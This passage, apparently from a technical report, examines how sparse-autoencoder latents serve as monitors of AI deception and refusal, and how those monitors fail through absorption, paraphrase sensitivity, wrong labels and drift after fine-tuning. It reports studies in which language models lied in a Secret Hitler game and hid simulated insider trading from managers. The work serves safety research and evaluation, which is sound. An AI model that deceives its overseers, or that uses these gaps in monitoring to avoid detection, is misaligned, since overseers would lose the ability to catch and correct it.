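Raising δ lowers this sum whenever p₁₁ is above zero, and the reconstruction error stays at zero. If the general concept occurs in 25% of activations and the specific one in 5%, full absorption cuts the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. A small SAE trained on artificial data with these frequencies recovered each concept exactly when the concepts occurred independently, but showed absorption when the specific concept occurred only together with the general one. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption still improves their reconstruction by freeing one of the k places for another latent.

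Absorption can occur even when the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one. When the specific concept came with the general one only 95% of the time, the general latent still fired on joint cases, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00. In another test, the general concept varied in strength, and its latent fell to 0.22 on a typical joint case. Such partial absorption can cause a monitor with a threshold to miss cases. If latent 4,817 fell in the same proportion as in the second test, a reply on which it used to peak at 3.1 would peak at about 0.7, below the invented threshold of 2.0.

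### The loss that precision does not reveal

Suppose latent 4,817 fires on 900 of 1,000 confirmed deceptive transcripts. The company trains a larger dictionary and finds a close counterpart, but narrower latents absorb 30% of the 900. The new latent fires on only the other 630, so recall falls from 90% to 63%. The 30% is invented, but it is within the range researchers have measured for latents that detect a word's first letter. In *C2R*, a paper on reducing absorption, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an absorption rate of 29.9% for one TopK dictionary with 65,536 latents.

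An engineer who checks only precision could easily miss this loss. Suppose both latents raise a false alarm on 0.1% of benign transcripts. On a test set of 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 benign transcripts, the old latent flags 900 correctly and one wrongly, and the new latent flags 630 correctly and one wrongly. Precision falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

The latent's strongest examples look as good as they did before. The absorbed transcripts never reach the labelling model, and the remaining 630 include plenty of clear cases of deception, so the new latent gets the same label as the old one. Chanin and colleagues observe that most research on what latents mean relies on such top examples, and that more rigorous studies have often measured only precision.

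The number of flags in daily use is not a reliable warning either. If 1,000 deceptive transcripts arrive with every million benign ones, the monitor's flags fall from 1,900 to 1,630, which the company might take as a sign that its model is more honest. If only ten arrive, the flags fall from about 1,009 to about 1,006, a drop too small for anyone to notice.

A recall test finds the loss directly. The company runs both dictionaries on the same confirmed cases and counts how many each one detects. Even 100 cases would be enough here, since the expected counts are 90 and 63 and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. But the cases have to cover the different kinds of deception. If the absorbed transcripts are all false sales claims and the test set contains only lies about completed work, the new latent will pass.

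### The cost of watching more latents

The obvious fix is to find the narrower latents and flag a transcript when any of them fires. Suppose the company watches the general latent and nine narrower ones, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On a million benign transcripts, each latent raises 1,000 false alarms. The total number of transcripts wrongly flagged ranges from 1,000, if all ten latents fire on the same ones, to 10,000, if they never overlap. If the errors are independent, the total is about 9,955, so the overlap must be strong to save much review work.

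| Monitor | Caught, of 1,000 deceptive | False alarms, per million benign | Correct share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old general latent | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| New general latent | 630 | 1,000 | 39% |
| New general latent and nine narrower ones | up to 900 | up to 10,000 | 8% with no overlap |

In the worst case, reviewers read 9,000 more benign transcripts to recover 270 deceptive ones, or about 33 for each. The company could raise the thresholds until each latent has a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which again limits total false alarms to 1,000, but it would then miss some deceptive transcripts.

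The company also can't assume that every absorbing latent is as precise as the general one. Partial absorption occurs even when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one, so a latent for sales talk could partly absorb deception even though most sales talk is honest. Flagging every transcript on which that latent fires would push the false-alarm rate far above 0.1%. And the engineers have to find the absorbing latents first. The one for "short" was only weakly aligned with the S probe, and a search for labels about first letters would have missed it.

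### Paraphrases near the TopK cutoff

A latent can also miss a case because someone worded it differently. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured each latent's sensitivity, the probability that a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses the same term. Huang, Jiang and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 and grouped the latents by how often they fire.

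When Huang and colleagues went from 3,072 latents with k = 32 to 12,288 with k = 128, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common latents stayed above 0.95. Because both dictionary size and k changed, this comparison could not show whether the larger dictionary caused the drop. The researchers therefore also trained dictionaries with every combination of three sizes and three values of k, using three seeds for each.

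| Setting | Values | Average sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|---|
| k | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Number of latents | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Increasing k caused nearly all of the loss. As k grows, the scores near the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can push a latent below the cutoff. One rare latent held the last of the 128 places, only 0.022 above the cutoff, and paraphrasing the sentence dropped it to rank 155. Paraphrasing removed 94.1% of the latents closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

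Chanin and colleagues found more absorption when fewer latents fire, so a low k makes absorption more likely. But a high k makes rare latents more sensitive to wording and less likely to reappear when the SAE is retrained with a new seed. The studies used different models and SAE designs, so they don't show which k is the best compromise, or whether a good compromise exists for a given monitor.

Huang and colleagues tried to repair the problem with an extra training term that uses pairs of texts and paraphrases. For each latent i that fires on the original, the term is proportional to

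max(0, γ − (a_i − B))

Here a_i is latent i's score on the paraphrase, B summarizes the scores of the eight latents just below the cutoff, and γ is the target lead of latent i over those eight. On 1,712 new pairs, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error barely changed. The method raised sensitivity by 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already 0.929, and made no clear difference on Gemma 2 9B.

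Even after the repair, a rare latent in GPT-2 missed about 45% of the new paraphrases. Some of these misses may be correct, because a latent that responds to a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase removes that word. The repaired latents also fired more often on paraphrases of other texts, and the gap between matching and mismatched paraphrases widened only from 0.238 to 0.248. In a monitor, additional false alarms could therefore offset part of the gain.

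Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations of up to 64 tokens before applying the SAE, whereas the monitor checks latent 4,817 token by token. Their "rare" group contained latents with a firing frequency between 0.5% and 5%. Like Lim and colleagues, they excluded rarer latents, which may include those for unusual kinds of lie.

### Penalizing absorption across a batch

Jin and colleagues try to prevent absorption during training. An ordinary sparsity penalty looks at one activation at a time, and on each one, using a single latent is cheaper than using two. Their method, cross-sample consistency regularization (C2R), adds a penalty that looks at how a latent behaves over a whole batch of activations:

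penalty = (1/F) Σ ρ_i² (‖Z_i‖ + ‖Z_n(i)‖)

F is the number of latents, and n(i) is the latent whose decoder column is most similar to that of latent i. ρ_i is the cosine between the two columns, or zero if that cosine is negative. ‖Z_i‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch.

A batch of four deceptive texts, the last of which is also a false sales claim, shows how the two kinds of penalty differ. Every concept has strength 1, and every decoder column has length 1.

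| | Deception latent | Sales latent | Sum of activations | ‖Z‖ of both latents, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Full absorption | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1.41 | 4.41 | 3.15 |

Absorption lowers the ordinary penalty but raises the batch norms. The factor ρ_i² confines the new penalty to latents with similar directions. Without it, training would also push unrelated concepts together. When Jin and colleagues removed the factor, reconstruction became much worse.

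The C2R experiments used dictionaries of 65,536 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 500 million tokens, and measured absorption with the first-letter task. At k = 100, C2R reduced the average absorption rate of BatchTopK dictionaries across five seeds from 19.1% to 6.6% without harming reconstruction. If a deception latent behaved like the first-letter latents, which nobody has shown, the hypothetical monitor would lose about 59 of its 900 transcripts instead of 172.

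It is less certain that C2R reduces absorption more than other methods do. OrtSAE, which penalizes similar decoder columns directly, had an absorption rate of 8.2%, and its 95% confidence interval overlaps with C2R's. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, but their reconstruction was slightly less accurate. The average number of latents per letter fell from 1.10 to 1.04 with C2R, but the confidence intervals overlap here too, so the evidence that C2R reduces splitting is weak. On Llama 3 8B, C2R cut absorption from 14.7% to 4.1%.

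Jin and colleagues prove that the batch norms in C2R discourage absorption only once absorption has passed a certain level, a condition that held for 88.1% of the pairs they checked. They have not tested C2R on models larger than 8 billion parameters, and they warn that it may suppress distinct concepts whose directions happen to be similar. These might include deception and fiction about deceit, which a monitor needs to distinguish. C2R also works only during training, so a company that adopts it has to replace its dictionary, then find and validate its deception latent again.

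## Deception latents that did not fire when models lied

Absorption can weaken a deception latent only if that latent detected lies before. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) got language models to lie and found that most latents labelled for deception did not fire. The researchers worked independently, without a computing budget, and call their findings preliminary. They didn't retrain any dictionary, so their study concerns whether a monitor built on these latents works before anyone replaces its dictionary.

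### The game and its five latents

The researchers adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which one faction wins by getting its secret leader elected president. Each model received a transcript of five finished rounds and took over as the Fascist Leader in the sixth, while other players demanded to know which side it was on. The rules forbade lying in speeches, but nobody enforced the ban and a new president could pardon offenders. The prompt stated the model's role, so a claim to be a Liberal was plainly false.

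All 38 models lied at least once. Six models also played a version with snails and slugs in place of the political factions, and all six lied there too. Each model had only 2 to 30 trials. Grok 3 lied least, in 2 of 10, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The prompt also told models to "PLAY THIS GAME RUTHLESSLY TO WIN". The researchers acknowledge that the results therefore can't show how often models lie without such encouragement.

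DeLeeuw and colleagues studied the internals of Gemma 2 using the public Gemma Scope dictionaries. They searched the latents' labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood", then monitored the matching latents while the model lied.

| Latent | Label | While the model lied |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly silent |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly silent |
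| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly silent |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly silent |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Fired reliably |

The first four latents also did not fire on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which a simulated stockbroker hid its insider trading from its managers.

Latent 5665 may not have detected the lie either. It may respond to secrecy, and because every player in the game has a hidden role, it could fire just as strongly when the model confesses. Comparing its activations on lies and confessions would settle this, but DeLeeuw and colleagues report activations only for lies.

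The paper also gives no firing rates and doesn't name the layer, so its text alone doesn't show which Gemma Scope dictionary to use for a replication. An appendix says that later tests used "the IT version of the SAE", the one for the chat model, but it doesn't make clear whether the labels came from that version too. If they came from another dictionary, the fact that latent 14971 did not fire is not evidence about deception.

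### Attempts to steer the lie

The researchers then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in the snail version by adjusting more than 100 latents through Goodfire's online interface, where −1 suppressed a latent completely and +1 maximized it. Llama, playing the leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail whether the latent labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. Suppressing a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the interface could control simpler topics.

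There were three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the output much less coherent. Maximizing "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to admissions of guilt, although the label has nothing to do with honesty. Maximizing "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it had been honest, so at least one latent with a deception label did affect lying.

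Failing to steer a model with a latent is only weak evidence against using that latent as a monitor. Suppressing a latent that is already inactive changes nothing, and a latent can track a property without influencing the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked the 16,384 latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary on a true-or-false task, once by how closely they aligned with a probe for truthfulness and once by how much they influenced the answer. Only two latents were in the top 16 of both rankings, though that is far more than expected by chance.

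Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) had more success with Qwen3-4B in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. Transcoders resemble SAEs but reconstruct a feedforward block's output from its input. The researchers told the model to keep a word secret, then asked for it. They selected 112 latents based on both their labels and whether steering them changed the response. Steering the ten most common ones downwards made the model reveal the word every time it had previously withheld it.

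This success is less surprising because the latents were chosen by their effect. Steering the same ten latents upwards made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it before, but also reveal the word in half the cases where it had withheld it. "Deception" here meant keeping a secret as instructed, which doesn't require a false statement. The two most influential latents were labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", so they may be closer to latent 5665 than to a detector of lies.

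### The insider-trading prompts

DeLeeuw and colleagues found a clearer signal when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempt a model to trade on inside information and sorted the responses of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into three groups. "Engagement" meant that the model executed the trade, "helpful" that it found the trade without executing it, and "refusal" covered everything else. They compared the activations of about 65,000 latents in each of two Goodfire dictionaries, one for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one for the 70B model. Engagement and refusal formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map of these activations for both dictionaries.

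But this comparison separates trading from refusing, rather than lying from honesty as a deception monitor must. A model that makes an illegal trade and openly reports it would count as engagement. The most discriminating latents in the 8B dictionary had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", and such latents would differ between the two groups of responses if only one group contained trade orders. The researchers also report no error rate on unseen prompts, so the clusters don't show how well a monitor built on them would work.

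### Three explanations for a silent latent

Suppose latent 4,817 in the invented monitor does not fire on a confirmed lie. Its label may be wrong. Perhaps it fires on stories of betrayal, which the labelling model called "deception". The dictionary may also lack the concept, so that even a combination of its latents cannot separate lies from honest replies. Or the latent may really represent deception, but a narrower latent has absorbed this kind of lie and fires instead.

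Engineers can tell these apart by running the latent on other kinds of lies and by training two supervised probes, one on the model's raw activations and one on all the latents in the dictionary.

| Explanation | Latent 4,817 on other kinds of lie | Probe on all latents | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Fires no more than on honest text about deceit | Works | Other latents that separate lies from honest replies |
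| Missing concept | Fires no more than on honest text about deceit | Fails, while the probe on raw activations works | Another dictionary, or the raw activations |
| Absorption | Fires on many of them | Works | A narrower latent that fires on the missed lies |

If the probe on raw activations also fails, the chosen layer may lack the information, or the labelled examples may be too few or too inconsistent, so the dictionary may not be the cause. If the probe on all latents works but no single latent does, the dictionary has spread the information across many latents, and a monitor that reads only one of them will miss it. To confirm absorption, the engineers can check whether the narrower latent carries part of the deception probe's direction and whether the model uses that part.

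*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared probes on Gemma 2 27B's raw activations with probes on latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents. The probes were trained on half of each of four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, a public benchmark, and tested on the other half. The average AUROC was 0.77 for both raw activations and latents, so that dictionary had lost little of the information the probe could use. These probes used activations from after a follow-up question about whether the model's last response was deceptive, whereas a monitor normally has to use activations from the response itself. Probes that used the response and were trained on other lies did little better than chance on most of the sets with either kind of input.

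DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't run these tests, so any of the three explanations could account for the four latents not firing. The results from Gemma 2 27B make a missing concept somewhat less likely, but they come from a different model and dictionary.

### Why a convincing label is weak evidence

Wrong labels are hard to notice because standard tests don't reliably expose them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with three versions whose training was restricted. One kept its decoder columns frozen at random values, another kept its encoder rows frozen at random values, and the third let each decoder column move no more than about 37 degrees from its random starting direction. Because this model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of 73,728 such columns could reach a given concept's direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵.

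The best of these versions still scored close to fully trained SAEs on standard benchmarks. Besides their high label scores, they reached 0.69 on sparse probing, which finds the latent that best separates two kinds of text and measures how accurately it classifies new examples. Fully trained SAEs reached 0.72. On causal editing, which swaps latent values to change one fact about something and leave its other facts alone, these versions scored 0.73 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

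The researchers attribute the probing result partly to dictionary size, since some of tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept by chance. Engineers searching a dictionary for a deception latent face the same problem. If 65,536 latents each fired at random on half of all texts, about 64 would fire on all five lies in a test set and on none of its five honest replies. Most real latents fire much less often, so fewer would match by chance, but engineers still need to test the latent they pick on fresh examples.

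These baselines don't show that trained latents are meaningless, since fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. An SAE with a frozen decoder can also train its encoder to respond to real patterns. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7. They present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A label score of 0.9 therefore gives a company little reason to trust latent 4,817 as a monitor.

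A label can accurately describe a latent's examples without showing what the latent misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, a language model wrote ten new texts resembling each latent's activating examples. Of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the missed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% for real activating texts, so the quality of the new texts doesn't explain the misses. Most of the well-labelled latents did better, but the study left out latents that fire too rarely to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens.

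### Validating a latent against confirmed lies

Behavioural validation requires confirmed lies, which are hard to obtain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement isn't enough, since the model may be mistaken. Liars' Bench addresses this by first establishing what the model believes. In one of its sets, an answer counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief when the model is under pressure to help with something harmful. Secret Agenda avoids the problem by stating the model's role in the prompt, but a model instructed to win a game may represent its false claim as a move in the game rather than as a lie.

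The lies should cover each kind that the company wants to catch, with a separate result for each. When Moustafa and colleagues tested Mistral Small on false denials of dangerous knowledge, a linear probe trained on other lies had an AUROC of about 0.14, much worse than guessing, because it usually scored the lies lower than the honest replies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. The researchers chose the probe for each type after seeing the results, so the 0.108 gain is an upper limit.

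Every lie needs an honest control on the same topic. In Secret Agenda, one control would be a Liberal who truthfully says "I am a Liberal", which uses the same words as the lie. Another would be a Fascist Leader who confesses, since that player has the same secret role as the liar. A latent that fires on the lie but on neither control is responding to more than the words or the role.

The test also needs hard negatives, which are honest texts about deception, such as a chapter of a spy novel, a report on a fraud trial or advice on recognizing scams. Suppose latent 4,817 fires on 240 of 300 lies and only 3 of 300 honest controls, but also on 210 of 300 hard negatives. It responds mainly to deception as a topic, but would have looked like a good monitor without the hard negatives.

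The engineers should choose the latent and fix τ on separate data before they look at the test set. They might set τ so that 1% of a large collection of honest replies exceed it. That rate may not hold on new kinds of text, so they should measure it again on the controls. *Telling FIBS* (2026) set the thresholds of several probes to flag 5% of 2,500 held-out honest examples. On a new test, two of the probes flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers from two small models. For most larger models, one of these probes flagged no more than 7% of honest answers.

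Recall at a stated false-alarm rate is the result to report, because a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good recall when few false alarms are acceptable. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect falsified claims by AI agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

The company has to rerun the procedure, including the choice of latent and threshold, for every new dictionary. If the engineers use the test set to pick the best of several new dictionaries, they need fresh cases to measure the chosen dictionary's recall.

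### How many lies the test needs

If a latent misses every one of n independent lies, its true recall r may still be above zero. The largest value compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 30, r is 9.5%, so a latent that did not fire on any of 30 lies could still fire on about one lie in ten.

| Lies tested, with no hits | Highest true recall at 95% confidence |
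|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A small test can still show that a latent is a poor monitor. A latent that catches half of all lies would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time. Showing that a latent works takes more cases. Even if it catches 27 of 30 lies, its true recall could be from about 73% to 98%.

The same formula applies to false alarms. If the latent flags none of 300 honest controls, its true false-alarm rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 wrongly flagged replies per million honest ones. To support a claim of 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 controls with no false alarms.

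These figures assume that the cases are independent. Thirty runs of the same Secret Agenda prompt share one transcript, one role and almost the same lie, so they show much more about how the latent behaves on that lie than about how it behaves on others.

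## Refusal latents read with a fixed dictionary after fine-tuning

Refusals are easier to confirm than lies, because the reply usually shows whether the model refused. That makes them a good test of what happens when a company updates its model but keeps its dictionary. After the update, a latent may fire on different text, and a latent that researchers labeled as a refusal latent may not have detected refusal even before the update.

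### The separation score

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal latents in Gemma 2 9B's chat version, using Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 latents. They read the latents at the token just before the reply begins, when the model is about to answer or refuse. Each latent j received a separation score:

Δ_j = f_j(refused harmful prompts) − f_j(answered harmless prompts)

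Here f_j is the share of prompts on which the latent's activation is above zero. A latent that fires on 70% of refused harmful prompts and 5% of answered harmless ones scores 0.65.

The first pool, loosely called "harmful," covers anything the model ought to decline. The researchers built 11 categories from four public datasets. Some categories contain requests for hate speech or help with a crime. Others contain requests that are incomplete, treat the model as a person, or ask a text-only model to transcribe audio.

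### Common and category-specific latents

To find out which latents the categories share, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 highest-scoring latents for each category. They report that 878 to 893 latents appear on all 11 lists, depending on the layer, but this contradicts the paper's pairwise comparisons. A latent on all 11 lists must be on any two of them, and at layer 20 two of the lists have only 767 latents in common. The pairwise figures likewise allow at most 787 shared latents at layer 9 and 731 at layer 31.

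Even this smaller core may be partly an artifact of the long lists. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,000 latents on each list scored above zero. If only 300 did, the other 700 would have scores of zero, and sorting that breaks ties by index would put many of the same latents on every list. Ten of the 11 categories also used the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes their lists more alike.

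The top ten latents are more informative. GPT-4 labelled them from the 20 prompts on which each fired most strongly.

| Latent | Category | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1779 | Common to all | Prohibited/illicit content |
| 13393 | Common to all | Impossible knowledge requests |
| 5638 | Common to all | Anthropomorphization queries |
| 5958 | Hate speech | Hate/harassment requests |
| 12536 | Help with crimes | Crime how-to requests |
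| 1934 | Unsupported requests | Unsupported media requests |

If the labels are accurate, a monitor that counts refusals by reading latent 12536 would miss most refusals of hate speech and nearly all refusals to transcribe audio. A common latent should cover more categories, but it is harder to interpret. With the model and dictionary unchanged, GPT-4 labelled latent 7137 "Missing-input/external-content requests" when given the combined data, "Malware and doxxing requests" when given prompts about crime, and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" when given unsupported requests.

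Refusal directions in the raw activations also differ between categories. Joad and colleagues computed one for each category by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on prompts the model should decline. The directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but those for general safety violations and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. A refusal monitor therefore needs several latents and a separate recall figure for each category.

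### Harmfulness and refusal in one score

All the labels in the table describe a kind of request rather than the act of refusing. This points to a confound in the separation score, because its two pools differ both in whether the model refused and in whether the prompt was harmful. Joad and colleagues left out harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused, because they regarded these as anomalous. But only those prompts can distinguish a latent for harm from a latent for refusal.

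Suppose one latent responds to harm and another to refusal, with these invented firing rates:

| | Model refused | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | Harm latent 90%, refusal latent 90% | Harm latent 85%, refusal latent 10% |
| Harmless prompt | Harm latent 10%, refusal latent 85% | Harm latent 5%, refusal latent 5% |

On the original pools, at the top left and bottom right, both latents score 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. On the other two pools, they behave in opposite ways. A company that used the harm latent to count refusals would record a refusal for 85% of the harmful prompts its model had answered, the cases it most needs to find.

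With all four pools, engineers can split the score into two effects. Write H for harmful and N for harmless, R for refused and A for answered:

refusal effect = ½ [(f_HR − f_HA) + (f_NR − f_NA)]

harm effect = ½ [(f_HR − f_NR) + (f_HA − f_NA)]

The two effects add up to the separation score, f_HR − f_NA. The harm latent has a refusal effect of 0.05 and a harm effect of 0.80. For the refusal latent, these values are reversed.

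Joad and colleagues didn't apply this test to their latents, but an appendix makes a similar comparison with raw activations. It compares the direction from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones with two directions that hold harmfulness constant. The cosine was only about 0.10 with the direction from answered to refused harmless prompts, and 0.47 with the direction from answered to refused harmful prompts. The first direction therefore includes some refusal, but also a good deal of something else. Joad and colleagues conclude that it is specific to harmful versus harmless prompts "rather than a generic 'refusal' axis".

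The answer may also depend on which token is read. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used all four kinds of prompt on three chat models. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful prompts that the model answered had activations closer to those of refused harmful prompts, so harmfulness mattered more. At the last token before the reply, their activations were closer to those of answered harmless prompts, so refusal mattered more. Joad and colleagues read their latents close to the reply, where refusal should matter more, but their cosine of 0.10 suggests that harmfulness still had a large influence in Gemma.

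Causal validation doesn't distinguish latents for refusal from latents for harm. When Joad and colleagues added the average direction of the ten highest-scoring latents, Gemma refused more harmful and harmless prompts, including at least 65% of the harmless ones at the highest strength. But Zhao and colleagues also induced refusals by adding a direction for harmfulness. A latent that makes a model refuse when amplified may therefore represent harm, with the model refusing in response.

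The difference between harm and refusal latents matters most after a model update. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning that made models accept harmful instructions barely changed the models' internal representation of harmfulness. If a company had mistaken a harm latent for a refusal latent, the latent would keep firing after such an update, and the monitor would keep recording refusals that no longer happened.

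### How base dictionaries reconstruct chat models

Companies turn a base model, trained only to continue text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it on conversations and human preferences. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dictionary trained on the base model still works after this change. They trained TopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with k = 100, at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They then froze the dictionaries and applied them to the matching chat models.

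The dictionaries reconstructed the chat models' activations fairly well. Switching from web text to conversations, while keeping the base model, raised the share of variance left unexplained by about 5%. Also switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite having a quarter of the training data. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

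Galichin and colleagues then passed the same web text through each base model and its chat version. They kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (13–17% of tokens) and counted the latents active in both models as a share of those active in either. This share ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, that means about 18 to 67 were active in both. The frozen dictionary could still describe the activations, but often with different latents.

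The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing concepts become active and creates few new ones. Their evidence that latents change is stronger than their evidence for this explanation. They measured overlap only where activations had changed most, and some of the turnover may come from latents near the TopK cutoff.

### Latents that began to fire on harmful instructions

To study refusal, Galichin and colleagues examined individual latents in layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They subtracted each latent's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones in both the base model and the chat model, using the same dictionary, which they had trained on the base model. Only five latents were among the 64 with the largest differences in both models. The other 59 in the chat model's top 64 had become much more selective for harmful instructions, relative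 to other latents, than they were in the base model.

This comparison reduces the confound in the separation score. A latent that responds only to harm should fire on the same harmful instructions in both models, whereas a latent linked to refusal should fire mainly in the chat model, which refuses far more often. But the researchers used a chat template for one model and a plain format for the other, and read the activations at a different token in each, so some of the 59 latents may respond to the template. Running both models on both formats would show how many do.

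The interventions give better evidence that the new latents matter for refusal. The researchers approximated the chat model's refusal direction by combining the directions of each model's top latents, then tested the two approximations on the chat model.

| Test on the chat model | Direction from the chat model's 64 latents | Direction from the base model's 64 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
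| Refusals of 100 harmless prompts after adding it | About 50% | Below 5% |
| Safe replies to 100 harmful prompts after removing it | About 10% | About 70% |

The chat model gave only safe replies before the last test, so the latents that became selective after fine-tuning influence refusal much more than those that were selective before. No single latent was enough, since the strongest one in the chat model had a cosine of only 0.10 with the refusal direction. Because the tests changed 64 latents together, they don't show which of the 64 a monitor should read.

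An engineer who had chosen refusal latents on the base model would have kept at most five of these 64 after fine-tuning. Their labels would not show the problem, because the labels belong to the unchanged dictionary. Freezing the dictionary does help in one way, since any change in its output on the same text must come from the model, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) points out. But only tests on known cases can show whether a latent still matches its label.

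### Checking reconstruction after an update

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested frozen probes on 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, layer and update. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, mostly did little harm, while fine-tuning often made the probes worse. These results are for probes, but a latent in a frozen dictionary is computed from the same altered activations.

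The easiest check is to compare the dictionary's reconstruction error before and after the update, on the same text and at the layer the monitor uses. The text has to stay the same because changing it did more damage than changing the model in Galichin and colleagues' experiments. The layer matters too. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained models repeatedly on their own output and compared them with copies trained on real text. For Gemma 2 2B, a frozen dictionary stayed almost as accurate at layer 5 but became much less accurate at layer 19.

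A large increase in reconstruction error shows that the dictionary no longer fits, but even when the increase is small, its latents may no longer detect the same things. In Pythia-160M, Gupte and colleagues restored most of the reconstruction by training the dictionary further on the changed model, but the best single latents remained less useful for classifying text. Classifiers that read all the latents did almost as well as they did on the copy trained on real text, so the information was still present but spread over more latents. This problem did not appear consistently in Gemma.

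*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model that relates images to text. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the activations so much that the original dictionary "effectively collapses". A gentler method kept the overall similarity of the activations at 1.0, the maximum, but the overlap in latents was only 0.67.

### Checking firing rates on fixed prompts

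The company therefore also has to run a fixed set of prompts through both versions of the model and compare how often each monitored latent fires. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* does something close to this with 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint, but it averages the activations over all the prompts before encoding them. Averaging is enough to track general drift, but it can hide a latent that has started or stopped firing on only three prompts. For a refusal monitor, engineers should record the result for each prompt and include both refused and answered examples of harmful and harmless prompts.

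Auditors also have to sort the prompts again by whether the model refuses them, because the updated model may refuse different ones. Suppose the old model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and the monitored latent fires on 90 of the 100. The new model refuses only 60, but the latent still fires on 88. Sorting the prompts again might show that it fires on 53 of the 60 refused prompts and 35 of the 40 answered ones, or about 88% of each group. In that case, the latent is detecting harmful requests but doesn't indicate whether the new model refuses them.

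Replies can be hard to sort because people don't always agree on what counts as a refusal. In Joad and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed on 90–95% of replies. In one disputed reply, a model said it couldn't give specific pest-control advice and then offered general information. Engineers can keep such replies in a separate group so that they don't make the comparison less clear.

### Setting a new threshold

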